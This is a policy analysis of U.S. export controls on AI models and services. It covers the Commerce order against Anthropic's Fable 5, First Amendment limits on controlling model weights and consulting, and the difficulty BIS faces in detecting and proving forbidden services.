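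Commerce normally sends is-informed letters privately, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they usually concern particular customers. A typical letter requires a chip company to get a licence to supply certain Chinese firms, so few others have to act on it. The June letter affected everyone who used Fable 5, and they learned of it from Anthropic. The text became public on 16 June only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The four House members had to ask what evidence Commerce had relied on and what would persuade it to lift the order.

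Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether Commerce treated similar companies alike. Commerce left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the market, even though Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary by Michael Aaron Cody, calls this hypocrisy. Cody points to a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had succeeded more often in the same test. Commerce may have had a good reason to worry more about Anthropic's models, but without a published standard, nobody can tell whether it acted for that reason.

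Some suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that Commerce was punishing the company. OpenAI also restricted a release, making GPT-5.6 available on 26 June only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). OpenAI did so at the government's request, whereas Anthropic was under threat of prosecution.

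The order also gave the government a strong bargaining position. Commerce ended it after Anthropic accepted security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026) reported. Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious safeguard failures, and staff and computing power for joint research. These measures may all be sensible, but neither provision that Lutnick cited makes them a condition for lifting a control, so another company could not have learned from the regulations what it would have to offer.

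Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power, based on third-party assessments and with protection against arbitrary decisions. The order lacked a test that officials would apply to everyone.

Hoefer describes two tests that Commerce might choose. It could control a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, in which case Anthropic's comparison with older models would be a strong defence. Or it could control any model with a sensitive ability, even if competing models have the same ability, which would make the comparison irrelevant. The first test requires detailed knowledge of every competing model. The second is easier to apply but could cover nearly all advanced models. Commerce did not say which test it had used, so a developer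 about to release a model in July 2026 could not tell whether it would receive a similar order.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could solve this by identifying the technical properties that concern it and publishing them in a temporary list entry, like the one it used for satellite-image software in 2020. Every developer could then check its own model against the entry, but BIS would again be writing a technical threshold.

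## Publication, research and free speech

When a developer posts a model's weights online for anyone to copy, the weights are no longer subject to the EAR, and BIS can no longer require a licence to export them. Weinstein and Wolf saw the U.S.-person control as a way around this limit, because it restricts what Americans do rather than what they publish. That distinction works well for an engineer paid by a missile laboratory, but much less well for a researcher whose only activity is speech.

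### Where item controls stop

BIS treats unclassified software or technology as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. The public can get it through, for example, a library, an open conference, a website or a subscription that anyone can buy. The exclusion for published material also covers a manuscript, data set or algorithm that an author submits to a journal, if the author intends it to become public upon acceptance.

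Some open-weight models may not count as published. WilmerHale noted in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that the exclusion of published weights from ECCN 4E091 depended on the terms of each model's licence. A developer that lets anyone download a model but forbids them to pass on copies may not have published it.

BIS has made two exceptions to the EAR's exclusion of published material, one for some encryption software and one for certain gun-making files posted online "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or machine tool. Model weights are more like a gun file than a journal article, since a computer can run them and a person cannot read them. BIS could draft a similar exception for weights, but it would have to defend the rule under the First Amendment. The rule would also come too late for any model already online, because developers lose control of weights once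 they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish, and on which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. A university group that trains a translation model and plans to publish everything can share its results with foreign students. It can let a sponsor check the paper for the sponsor's own secrets, but if it decides to keep the results proprietary, they come under the EAR. Unpublished weights that a company lends to the group do not become research results just because researchers use them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a large part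 of academic research still qualifies.

### The claim that the control restricts only conduct

Weinstein and Wolf wrote in their CSET article that U.S.-person controls apply even when all the software involved is open source or comes from fundamental research. They added that the controls raise no "prior restraint" problem, because BIS would be regulating Americans' activities, "not the information or software they release to the world". A prior restraint is a rule or order that blocks speech in advance, for instance by requiring a permit. American courts presume that most such restraints are unconstitutional.

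In the eCFR text of section 744.6, BIS excludes published information and fundamental research from the chip rule in paragraph (c)(2) but not from the weapons and military-intelligence prohibitions in paragraph (b). Those prohibitions specifically cover the movement of items outside the EAR, which include published software. The main reason to doubt that paragraph (b) covers published information and fundamental research is BIS's remark in the 2024 draft that a wider exclusion was already its policy.

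Weinstein and Wolf cite no cases for the second half, which matters more because speakers are likely to challenge a control that applies to published material.

### Encryption code in the courts

The closest software cases come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing it (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

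By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the encryption rules were part of the EAR. In 1999 Judge Fletcher, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they made scientists get a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed, which is close to Weinstein and Wolf's argument. The panel rejected this because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

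*Bernstein* has no binding force. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled. According to Internet Library, a site that summarises internet cases, Judge Bright joined the original majority but saw merit in the dissent.

Peter Junger taught encryption as part of a course on computer law. He wanted to post his own programs online and feared that the export rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to the course, according to the ACLU of Ohio. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court said they should apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important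 government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restrict no more speech than that interest requires. It did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and sent the case back for a decision on the amended regulations.

These cases help an American who releases AI training code. Mark and Scher (2025) observe in *Governing AI R&D* that engineers write such code in languages like Python, and that they read and discuss it. But the protection is limited, because later courts have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2008 a federal court let a prosecution go ahead against an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions.

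The cases are less useful as a guide to consulting, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to address anyone who was interested, and neither was helping a foreign weapons programme. Section 744.6 would also have restricted Junger's class less than the encryption rules did. His students' nationalities would not have mattered, and he would have needed a licence only if he knew that his teaching might assist a listed programme or user.

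### Teaching a forbidden group

The Supreme Court considered activity much closer to consulting in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the government has designated as terrorist. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American organisation, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to use law to resolve disputes peacefully.

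The government argued that the ban regulated conduct. The Court disagreed, because the group planned only to speak, and whether it broke the law depended on what it said. The Court nevertheless upheld the ban by six votes to three. Mark and Scher explain that the justices called the fight against terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order" and accepted that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either of the designated groups in the case was about to attack the United States.

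Weinstein and Wolf may be right that BIS can restrict expert help to a weapons programme, but their reason is wrong where the help consists of talking. A court would probably treat this as a restriction on speech and ask whether national security justifies it.

*Humanitarian Law Project* is a limited precedent for section 744.6. The terrorism law in that case banned help that Americans gave in coordination with a designated group or under its direction. They could still speak independently, even in the group's favour. Anyone could look up which groups the government had designated, whereas BIS defines most military-intelligence users by what they do. The terrorism law was also a criminal ban, while section 744.6 requires people to get permission first. That makes it closer to the rules in *Bernstein*, and the Court did not decide in *Humanitarian Law Project* when officials may license speech.

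### Three activities

Suppose a Chinese missile laboratory hires an American to make its models train faster. She configures its computers and writes programs for it to run, which is conduct. She also explains things on calls, which is speech under *Humanitarian Law Project*. BIS should be able to require a licence for all of it. She knows who the client is and works under its direction, and the government's interest in stopping missile development is at least as serious as its interest in that case. It makes little difference that she uses only published methods, because the laboratory is paying for her skill in applying them.

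The national security argument weakens as the client becomes less dangerous. If BIS used its 2022 authority to cover every foreign police force, it would have to explain why national security requires an American to get permission before advising one on patrol schedules. A court might accept that explanation for a force that runs mass surveillance but not for a village police force.

At a conference, a researcher from a Chinese university asks an American why his training run keeps failing, and she answers from unpublished work that she intends to publish. The fundamental-research exclusion keeps her answer outside the EAR's item controls. Paragraph (b) of section 744.6 has no such exclusion. She still needs no licence, because she doesn't know of any connection with weapons or military intelligence.

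If a U.S. person knows that the man asking her a question designs missiles, her answer might count as a "service" that may assist the missile programme, although BIS has not explained whether an unpaid remark is a service. The argument that the rule regulates conduct rather than speech is weak here, since all she does is speak. BIS could still cite *Humanitarian Law Project*, but it would be relying on a single conversation without a contract. She could also publish the same advice in a paper, which he could read the next day. The Supreme Court tolerated a similar oddity when it distinguished independent speech from coordinated help, but BIS would struggle to show that preventing her from answering him achieved much.

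An is-informed notice would raise a harder problem. BIS could use one to announce that answering technical questions from certain laboratories "could involve" forbidden support, and an American would then need permission to talk to people she had no reason to suspect. Neither *Humanitarian Law Project* nor the chip rule goes that far. The chip rule does not require knowledge of the final use, but it applies to people who ship or service items.

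The conduct argument fails almost completely for published model weights, because the activity BIS would be restricting is the release itself. Weinstein and Wolf's own wording excludes what Americans "release to the world". BIS could argue that posting a model is a service to foreign military intelligence, since the developer must know that some unit will probably download it. BIS has not adopted that reading, which would require its permission for almost any useful open model, however small.

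Mark and Scher think *Humanitarian Law Project* would help the government restrict open releases, because a dangerous model could save terrorists time and money just as training them could. The comparison is reasonable with respect to the harm but poor with respect to the speech, because the Court upheld a ban on helping particular groups, whereas a developer who posts weights is addressing everybody.

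BIS also could not simply require developers to keep foreign military users out. Developers would have to check who was downloading the model, and Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such checks would destroy open access. A U.S.-person control therefore cannot replace a technical threshold if the aim is to stop Americans from publishing dangerous models. It can at most restrict what they do for particular users after publication.

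### Whether model weights are speech

If the government tried to license publication directly, the legal outcome might depend on whether model weights are speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this. Rozenshtein argues that they generally are not, because people do not use them to communicate. An engineer can read and understand the source code of a small model, but she can learn almost nothing from a file of billions of numbers until she runs it or analyses it with special tools. He quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who points out that a padlock also conveys information about how padlocks work. If conveying information were enough to make something speech, the First Amendment would cover nearly everything.

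Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion. They compare weights to object code, since both instruct a machine rather than a person, and write that the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code. According to Rozenshtein, however, the panel expressly left open whether object code is protected, so the comparison supports the government's position less than Mark and Scher suggest.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes the government's side for another reason. It defends a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models, arguing that a state may restrict model weights because of what they enable, just as it may ban all fires in a dry year even though this stops protesters from burning effigies. It accepts that a rule could still fail if officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it.

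The opposing argument focuses on what models produce. Another Lawfare essay describes language models as models of "pure speech" and argues for strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on Americans' right to receive information from any source and on a developer's right to make editorial choices, such as selecting training data and designing guardrails. His argument about outputs also matters for weights, because nobody can receive a model's answers if the government prevents everyone from running it.

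Rozenshtein anticipated this argument and compared a ban on weights with a ban on selling a video game, which could violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. He replied that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they do not need the weights. That reply has weakened since 2024. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026), Vagle described open-weight models as surging in popularity in the United States. A rule that took away a model people run on their own computers would burden them more than Rozenshtein assumed, although they could often switch to a hosted model.

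On balance, model weights look more like a machine part than a publication, but users' free speech claim is too serious for the government to safely ignore. Thorlin (2026) thinks, in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, that the Court's rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. This is sensible, since a court might not settle the question until years after a scheme began. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech:

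- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A licensing scheme might not need the procedural safeguards required for prior restraints if a court decided that it regulated only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of content. A rule based on whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen would have trouble qualifying.

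Section 744.6 does poorly by these standards. Its test for weapons work, whether the help would make a "material contribution", is reasonably clear, but the "could involve" test for notices is not. BIS's general rules call for a decision within 90 days, but officials can refer an application to the President, who has no deadline. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, although people can still bring constitutional claims. BIS presumes that it will refuse applications involving military intelligence, which places the burden on the applicant.

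These faults matter little for the missile consultant, because the government could probably forbid her work outright. They matter more for the researcher at the conference, and they would matter most if BIS used the section to control publication.

The federal government has so far avoided a formal test. A 2026 executive order, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), rejected mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution of new AI models". In August the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently left out open-weight models, according to MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described a de facto licensing system whose framework the administration had not released, so the public could not tell which models it covered.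 If officials used an unpublished framework to stop a developer from posting weights, the restriction would lack the first of the four safeguards.

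## Whom the control reaches and how violations are found

After a developer publishes a model's weights, BIS can use section 744.6 only against Americans who help particular users with the model. That achieves little if those users don't need American help, or if BIS never learns about it.

### Who is bound

The definition of a U.S. person depends on legal status and location, so two people who do the same work for the same client can have different duties.

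| Person or company | Bound by section 744.6? |
|---|---|
| U.S. citizen employed by a bank in Dubai | Yes |
| Indian engineer on a work visa in Texas | Yes |
| The same engineer after moving back to Bangalore | Generally no |
| London branch of a U.S. company | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a U.S. company, incorporated in Britain | Not directly, though its American staff are |
| Chinese engineer in Beijing | No |

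The gap for subsidiaries is the most useful one to a large company, but the company can't simply hand a subsidiary the forbidden work. According to a footnote in the CSET article, the control also affects foreigners abroad who act on behalf of a U.S. person. An American manager who assigned the work might herself be supporting the client.

The EAR forbid anyone to cause a violation, so BIS can also punish foreigners who do. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Exyte $1.5 Million for Unlicensed Transfers to China's SMIC* (2026) describes a settlement in which Exyte's Chinese arm had "caused" violations involving equipment for China's largest chipmaker. In principle, BIS could bring the same charge against a foreign client that knowingly hires an American for forbidden work, though it would have trouble collecting a fine from a client such as a Chinese missile laboratory.

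### How much American help a foreign user needs

BIS first used the section on a large scale against chip plants. American help was hard to replace there because chipmaking machines need constant servicing and U.S. companies dominated parts of the industry. Wolf (2024) testified to the U.S.-China commission that such dominance makes unilateral controls almost always effective in the short term. Their effect fades as foreign manufacturers learn to do without American parts and tools.

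An open-weight model needs no servicing by its maker. A user downloads it once and runs it with free software on their own computers. Adapting the model to a new task takes some skill, but the methods are public and engineers in many countries know them.

The user can also choose a model that no American built. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released highly competitive open-weight models despite U.S. limits on chips. It attributes DeepSeek's progress to better memory management and synthetic data (training data generated by other models). Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 also suggests that a foreign user could get at least some of the worrying abilities without an American model or adviser.

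American help is still scarce in a few areas. Chatham House accepts that export controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, so an American cloud company has something valuable to withhold. An engineer who has worked on the largest training runs does too, because she knows methods that her employer never published. An army unit can summarise intercepted messages without her help, but a laboratory whose very large training run keeps failing might pay a great deal for an hour of her time.

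The control is therefore likely to matter more for building advanced models than for using existing ones. This fits poorly with section 744.6, because the user named there often does not build the models it uses. A military-intelligence unit can wait for a civilian laboratory to publish a better model and then download it.

### Whether allies could impose the same control

If Americans have to refuse a client, the client can try to hire a British or German engineer instead. Allied governments already have some power to stop this, mostly when the work involves weapons of mass destruction.

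Article 8 of the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items covers technical assistance, including advice and training given by telephone. A provider needs authorisation if national authorities have told it that the items involved may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. The article applies only to help with items on the EU's control list, unless a member state has extended it to unlisted ones. It therefore still relies on the kind of technical description that Weinstein and Wolf hoped to avoid, and would usually not cover help with an ordinary open-weight model.

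The UK's Export Control Order 2008 is closer to section 744.6. It restricts technical assistance with anything, listed or not, if the provider knows or has been told by the government that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction. The restriction can apply to British nationals abroad as well as to people in the UK, so working from Singapore would not make it lawful for a British engineer to replace an American at a missile laboratory.

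The larger gap is in military and intelligence work that has no link to such weapons. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment in 2023, but Wolf noted that neither country restricted its citizens' support for advanced chip production in China. Allied laws are still largely limited to the aims of the 1990s system.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than legal drafting. Wolf found that most people he met at export control conferences abroad did not accept the security case for the new China controls. He summarised one common view as "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Some understood the American reasoning and quietly welcomed the controls because their own companies would gain business.

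Allies have gone further where they agree on the threat. In October 2025 the EU banned European companies from supplying AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government, as part of its sanctions over Ukraine. Such a ban requires no threshold for the model and no proof of a particular military use. Allies have no comparable agreement on China.

The U.S. government has since tried to use trade negotiations to get allies to adopt similar controls. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 cites trade agreements that require several countries to align with U.S. controls and cooperate on enforcement. BIS concedes that controls still differ, particularly on chipmaking equipment. Allies already regulate this equipment but have yet to agree on the rules, so an agreement on what their citizens may tell a Chinese client is probably some way off.

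### How BIS would learn of a service

For goods, BIS can read the export papers and also send someone to see whether an item is where the buyer promised it would be. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 such end-use checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. It also recorded 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods.

Those methods are almost useless for detecting advice. If an American in Singapore uses video calls to teach a Chinese military-intelligence unit how to tune a model, she files no export data, and an inspector who visited the unit would find nothing with her name on it.

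BIS would have to learn about the calls from people or from intelligence. BIS takes confidential tips and encourages companies to disclose their own violations by offering lower penalties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Enforcement (EE)*, a separate analysis office in BIS searches public, intelligence and privileged government sources for possible violators.

These channels work much better for companies than for individuals. A cloud provider with a forbidden customer has contracts, invoices and usage logs, and its compliance staff may want to report what they find. A company that buys the provider may also discover the customer. The engineer in Singapore has no colleagues to report her and little reason to report herself. BIS's best chance of catching her may be that an intelligence agency is already watching her client, but the agency might not want to reveal that in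 court.

Investigators can also pose as the client. In October 2025 the government arrested Canyon Amarys, a National Guardsman, for an attempted violation of the Export Control Reform Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *National Guardsman Arrested and Charged with Export Violation* describes a meeting with "someone he believed to be a Russian intelligence agent", at which he allegedly signed a one-page agreement. The phrase suggests an undercover operation. Such operations produce strong evidence of what a person knew, but investigators must first identify someone worth approaching.

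### What proves knowledge

BIS has to show that a U.S. person providing a service knew it might assist a listed programme or user. Recent cases about goods suggest that BIS is becoming more willing to infer knowledge from circumstances.

The chip-design software company Cadence sold tools and technology worth about $45 million to China's National University of Defense Technology, which was using an alias. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to pay $140 million to resolve criminal and civil cases. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (Carlson, 2025) notes that BIS's part of the settlement was based not only on what the company actually knew but also on what it had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable. Of the 61 violations in BIS's case, 57 were under the provision on acting with knowledge.

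An earlier warning can also establish what a company knew. Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over equipment for SMIC. According to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026), the company routed the machines through South Korea, and BIS alleged 54 unlicensed reexports. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) reports that BIS cited evidence of active evasion after it sent an is-informed letter in 2020.

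BIS could send the same kind of letter to an AI company or a consultant. The recipient could then no longer claim not to know that a licence was necessary, but BIS would still need evidence that they did the work after receiving the letter. In the Applied Materials case, that evidence included 54 shipments of heavy machinery.

In an AI case, the best evidence would probably come from the work itself, such as a contract that names the client, training data consisting of satellite pictures of American ships, or messages about the model's purpose. An American who worked through an intermediary and received only harmless-looking data could plausibly, and perhaps truthfully, deny knowing whom she was helping.

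BIS gives some guidance on how much checking it expects, but the guidance in section 744.6 itself concerns chip plants. The eCFR text lists public information, the capability of the items, market data and end-use statements as things to review. An American can also ask BIS for an opinion about a specific plant, but a similar opinion about an AI laboratory could be out of date once the laboratory starts its next project.

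### What a violator risks

According to BIS's *Penalties*, a criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors must prove that the person acted wilfully, which generally means knowing the conduct was unlawful. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Under the civil formula, the maximum fine can be a much larger multiple of a consultant's fee than of a large company's contract. If a cloud provider has a forbidden contract worth $50 million, BIS can seek up to $100 million, or twice its value. If a consultant earns $60,000, twice the value is $120,000, so the fixed maximum of $374,474 applies, which is more than six times her fee. But if she considered only the money and expected a single fine, she would still profit on average as long as the chance of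 paying it was below 16 per cent.

Peters (2026), the Commerce Department official in charge of export enforcement, told Congress that such fines are too low to punish and deter. He compared them with fines for arms-export violations, which can reach about $1.2 million per transaction. A higher maximum would help, but for services that leave few traces, a higher chance of detection might deter more people than a larger fine.

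BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges, which bars her from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR and bars others from dealing with her in one. A denial can ruin a manufacturer that depends on American parts, but it would do less harm to a consultant who works abroad with published models and foreign computers.

### The enforcement record

Penalties under section 744.6 for a service alone are very hard to find. None of the administrative cases that BIS describes for fiscal year 2025 clearly concerns only a service. The cases involve items such as silicon wafers, aircraft parts and chip-design tools. The main settlements of early 2026 also concerned equipment.

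BIS's criminal cases show a similar pattern. BIS names 63 people and companies convicted in fiscal year 2025 after its investigations, and 28 of those cases involved firearms, ammunition or gun parts. Much of the rest involved aircraft parts, electronics and other goods. BIS's short case descriptions include no American who advised a foreign weapons programme or military-intelligence unit without supplying an item.

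The control may work despite the lack of cases. When BIS restricted help to Chinese chip plants in 2022, some American staff withdrew within days, and BIS had no reason to penalise people who had stopped. Prosecutors may also bring cases under another law, since section 744.6 doesn't apply where another department already controls the activity. Still, there is no run of successful cases to show that BIS can detect forbidden services.

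Cases under other laws show that the government can punish people for what they do as well as what they ship. In September 2021 three former U.S. intelligence and military personnel, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, settled charges over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. They had worked in the country for an American firm with State Department authorisation, then moved to the Emirati company, which had none, and helped it build and run systems that could break into a phone without any action by its owner.

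The Justice Department said the men had been told several times that this work was a defence service under ITAR and needed a licence. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total, cooperate with investigators and accept limits on their future work. In return, prosecutors deferred the charges and agreed to drop them after three years if the men complied.

This case resembles what Weinstein and Wolf had in mind, because Americans were selling their skills to a foreign government for surveillance. Section 744.6 would not have covered it, since the Emirates are not listed in its military-intelligence provision. The government had unusually good evidence. The men had worked in a team, their previous employer had held the right authorisation, and a former colleague had described the operation to Reuters in 2019.

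Virgil Griffith's case was closer to pure speech. Griffith, an American cryptocurrency developer living in Singapore, spoke at a blockchain conference in Pyongyang in April 2019 after the State Department refused him permission to go. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to provide services to North Korea in breach of U.S. sanctions. He pleaded guilty, and in April 2022 a judge sentenced him to 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The judge later shortened the sentence by seven months.

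His lawyers argued that he told the audience only what anyone could find online. The case suggests that an American can go to prison for a talk that mostly repeats public information. But the sanctions covered services to North Korea as a whole, so prosecutors did not have to trace his advice to a weapons programme. They also discovered the trip easily, because he had asked for permission beforehand and talked to the FBI afterwards.

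A third case is still open. In February 2026 the government arrested a former Air Force pilot named Brown and charged him with training Chinese military pilots without authorisation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Air Force Pilot Arrested* cites the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR. Flight training is a service too, but it usually requires an instructor to travel and spend time with students, whereas an AI adviser can do the whole job from home.

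### BIS's capacity

BIS's enforcement arm had $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Peters told Congress in February 2026 that its resources were "spread thin" and that misuse of American technology was outpacing them. The President had requested a 123 per cent increase, and Congress had recently provided more money, which BIS planned to spend partly on staff and data analysis. Neither Peters's testimony nor BIS's annual report gives a total for enforcement staff.

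The annual report also reveals little about how often Americans apply for licences for their services. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, taking 62 days on average, but it did not publish a separate number for the activities of U.S. persons. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether people comply with section 744.6 by applying, turn the work down, or ignore the rule.

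Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few big cases explain most of the rise. Cadence's $95 million civil penalty made up 88 per cent of all civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year. These cases show that BIS can win against a large company with detailed records, which is encouraging for controls on cloud providers but is little evidence that BIS could enforce controls on freelancers.

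A rule based on knowledge also depends on people understanding it. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) found that government training and outreach had slowed while penalties rose, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes the department engaging less with industry. However, BIS reports that it answered 35,516 telephone and email inquiries in the 2025 fiscal year, about 15 per cent more than the year before. Answering inquiries only helps people who already suspect that they need a licence, so it would not reach a machine-learning consultant who has never heard of section 744.6.

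### Screening ten million accounts

The consultant has a few clients and can question each of them, while a company that sells access to an AI model may have millions of users it has never met.

BIS already expects some sellers of computing power to screen their users. A January rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the recipient to have procedures that prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains that the restrictions cover users located in, or with a parent company based in, eight places including China and Russia, as well as users restricted under part 744. A company registration may show where a customer's parent is based, but it is much less likely to show that the customer works for military intelligence.

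Suppose an AI provider has 10 million accounts, and 100 belong to users it may not serve. Its screening system flags 90 per cent of the prohibited users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

- correct flags: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

About one in 1,100 of the provider's 100,089 flagged accounts belongs to a prohibited user. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing them all would take about 19 people working full-time for a year. If the provider instead suspends every flagged account, it cuts off about 1,100 innocent users for each prohibited one and still misses ten prohibited users.

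These figures are illustrative, but when prohibited users are very rare, a provider with even a low false-alarm rate will flag far more innocent accounts than prohibited ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the provider could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 innocent accounts.

A second check would help. The table assumes that this check has the same error rates as the first and that its errors are independent of the first's. The table also shows a smaller business with 2,000 large contracts, 20 of them with prohibited customers.

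| What the provider screens | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million accounts, one check | 90 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
| 10 million accounts, two checks | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 2,000 large contracts, one check | 18 | about 20 | 48% |

Assuming the two checks are independent is generous, because a spy who opens an account with a false company name and a foreign payment card may get past both for the same reason.

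In the first case, a flag means a probability of 0.09 per cent, far short of the "high probability" that counts as knowledge, so a provider would not violate section 744.6(b) merely by serving a flagged user. It also would not violate that paragraph by serving the ten users it missed, if it had no other sign of who they were.

But the provider can't safely ignore its flags. Some will rest on serious evidence, such as a user uploading military documents, and BIS treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. The provider therefore has to rank its flags and investigate the most serious ones. BIS has not explained how strong a statistical warning must be before it counts as a red flag that a company has to resolve.

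This uncertainty gives providers a reason not to screen carefully, because screening creates a written record of suspicious users that investigators can later use against them. Looking less closely leaves less of this evidence, although BIS could accuse a provider of wilful blindness if it had plainly chosen not to look. BIS could reduce the problem by promising not to penalise a provider that ran a reasonable screening system, investigated the strongest flags and still missed someone.

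Custom training and very large computing contracts, in the bottom row of the table, involve few customers, so the provider can question all of them. A knowledge-based control is far more workable for these services than for a chatbot that anyone with an email address can use.

### Enforcing a threshold instead

Technical thresholds also depend on exporters' honesty, because exporters initially classify their own items and BIS doesn't check every shipment. Even a clear threshold doesn't stop smugglers. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of American servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The defendants allegedly knew that the servers needed a licence.

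But an item control gives BIS two advantages. The item is evidence, because an inspector can look for a server or test a chip. BIS can also often impose a civil penalty without proving what the exporter knew, whereas it always has to show knowledge for services under paragraph (b). GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, paid $500,000 for sending $17 million worth of wafers to a listed Chinese company. BIS recorded 74 violations in that case, none of them under the provision on acting with knowledge. Hallewell Ventures paid $374,474 because a single jet flew from the Maldives to Russia without a licence.

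Model weights would have had only some of these advantages. A developer can send them over the internet without going through customs, and a seized copy would not be enough to show whether the model was over the limit. An exporter who sent controlled weights over an encrypted connection might have been as hard to catch as an adviser on a video call.

BIS would have had to watch more people under a control on U.S. persons' activities than under a compute threshold. When it wrote ECCN 4E091, few companies could afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and officials could have named most of those companies. Officials have no similar list of Americans who know how to tune a model.

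## What each kind of control costs U.S. firms and researchers

Export controls cause American companies to lose sales, staff and time, and how much of each they lose depends on what the rule restricts. A control on items stops companies from selling to some customers. A control on U.S. persons doesn't restrict the products themselves, but it makes an American employee a legal risk to a foreign company and requires anyone who sells a service to find out what each client does. When companies can't tell what either kind of rule covers, they also turn down lawful business.

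### Sales lost to item controls

The best measurements come from U.S. companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on its lists. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched BIS's listings with a commercial database of who supplies whom. They found 156 affected suppliers whose share prices they could track between 2010 and 2022. For revenue and jobs, they compared affected suppliers with similar-sized companies in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

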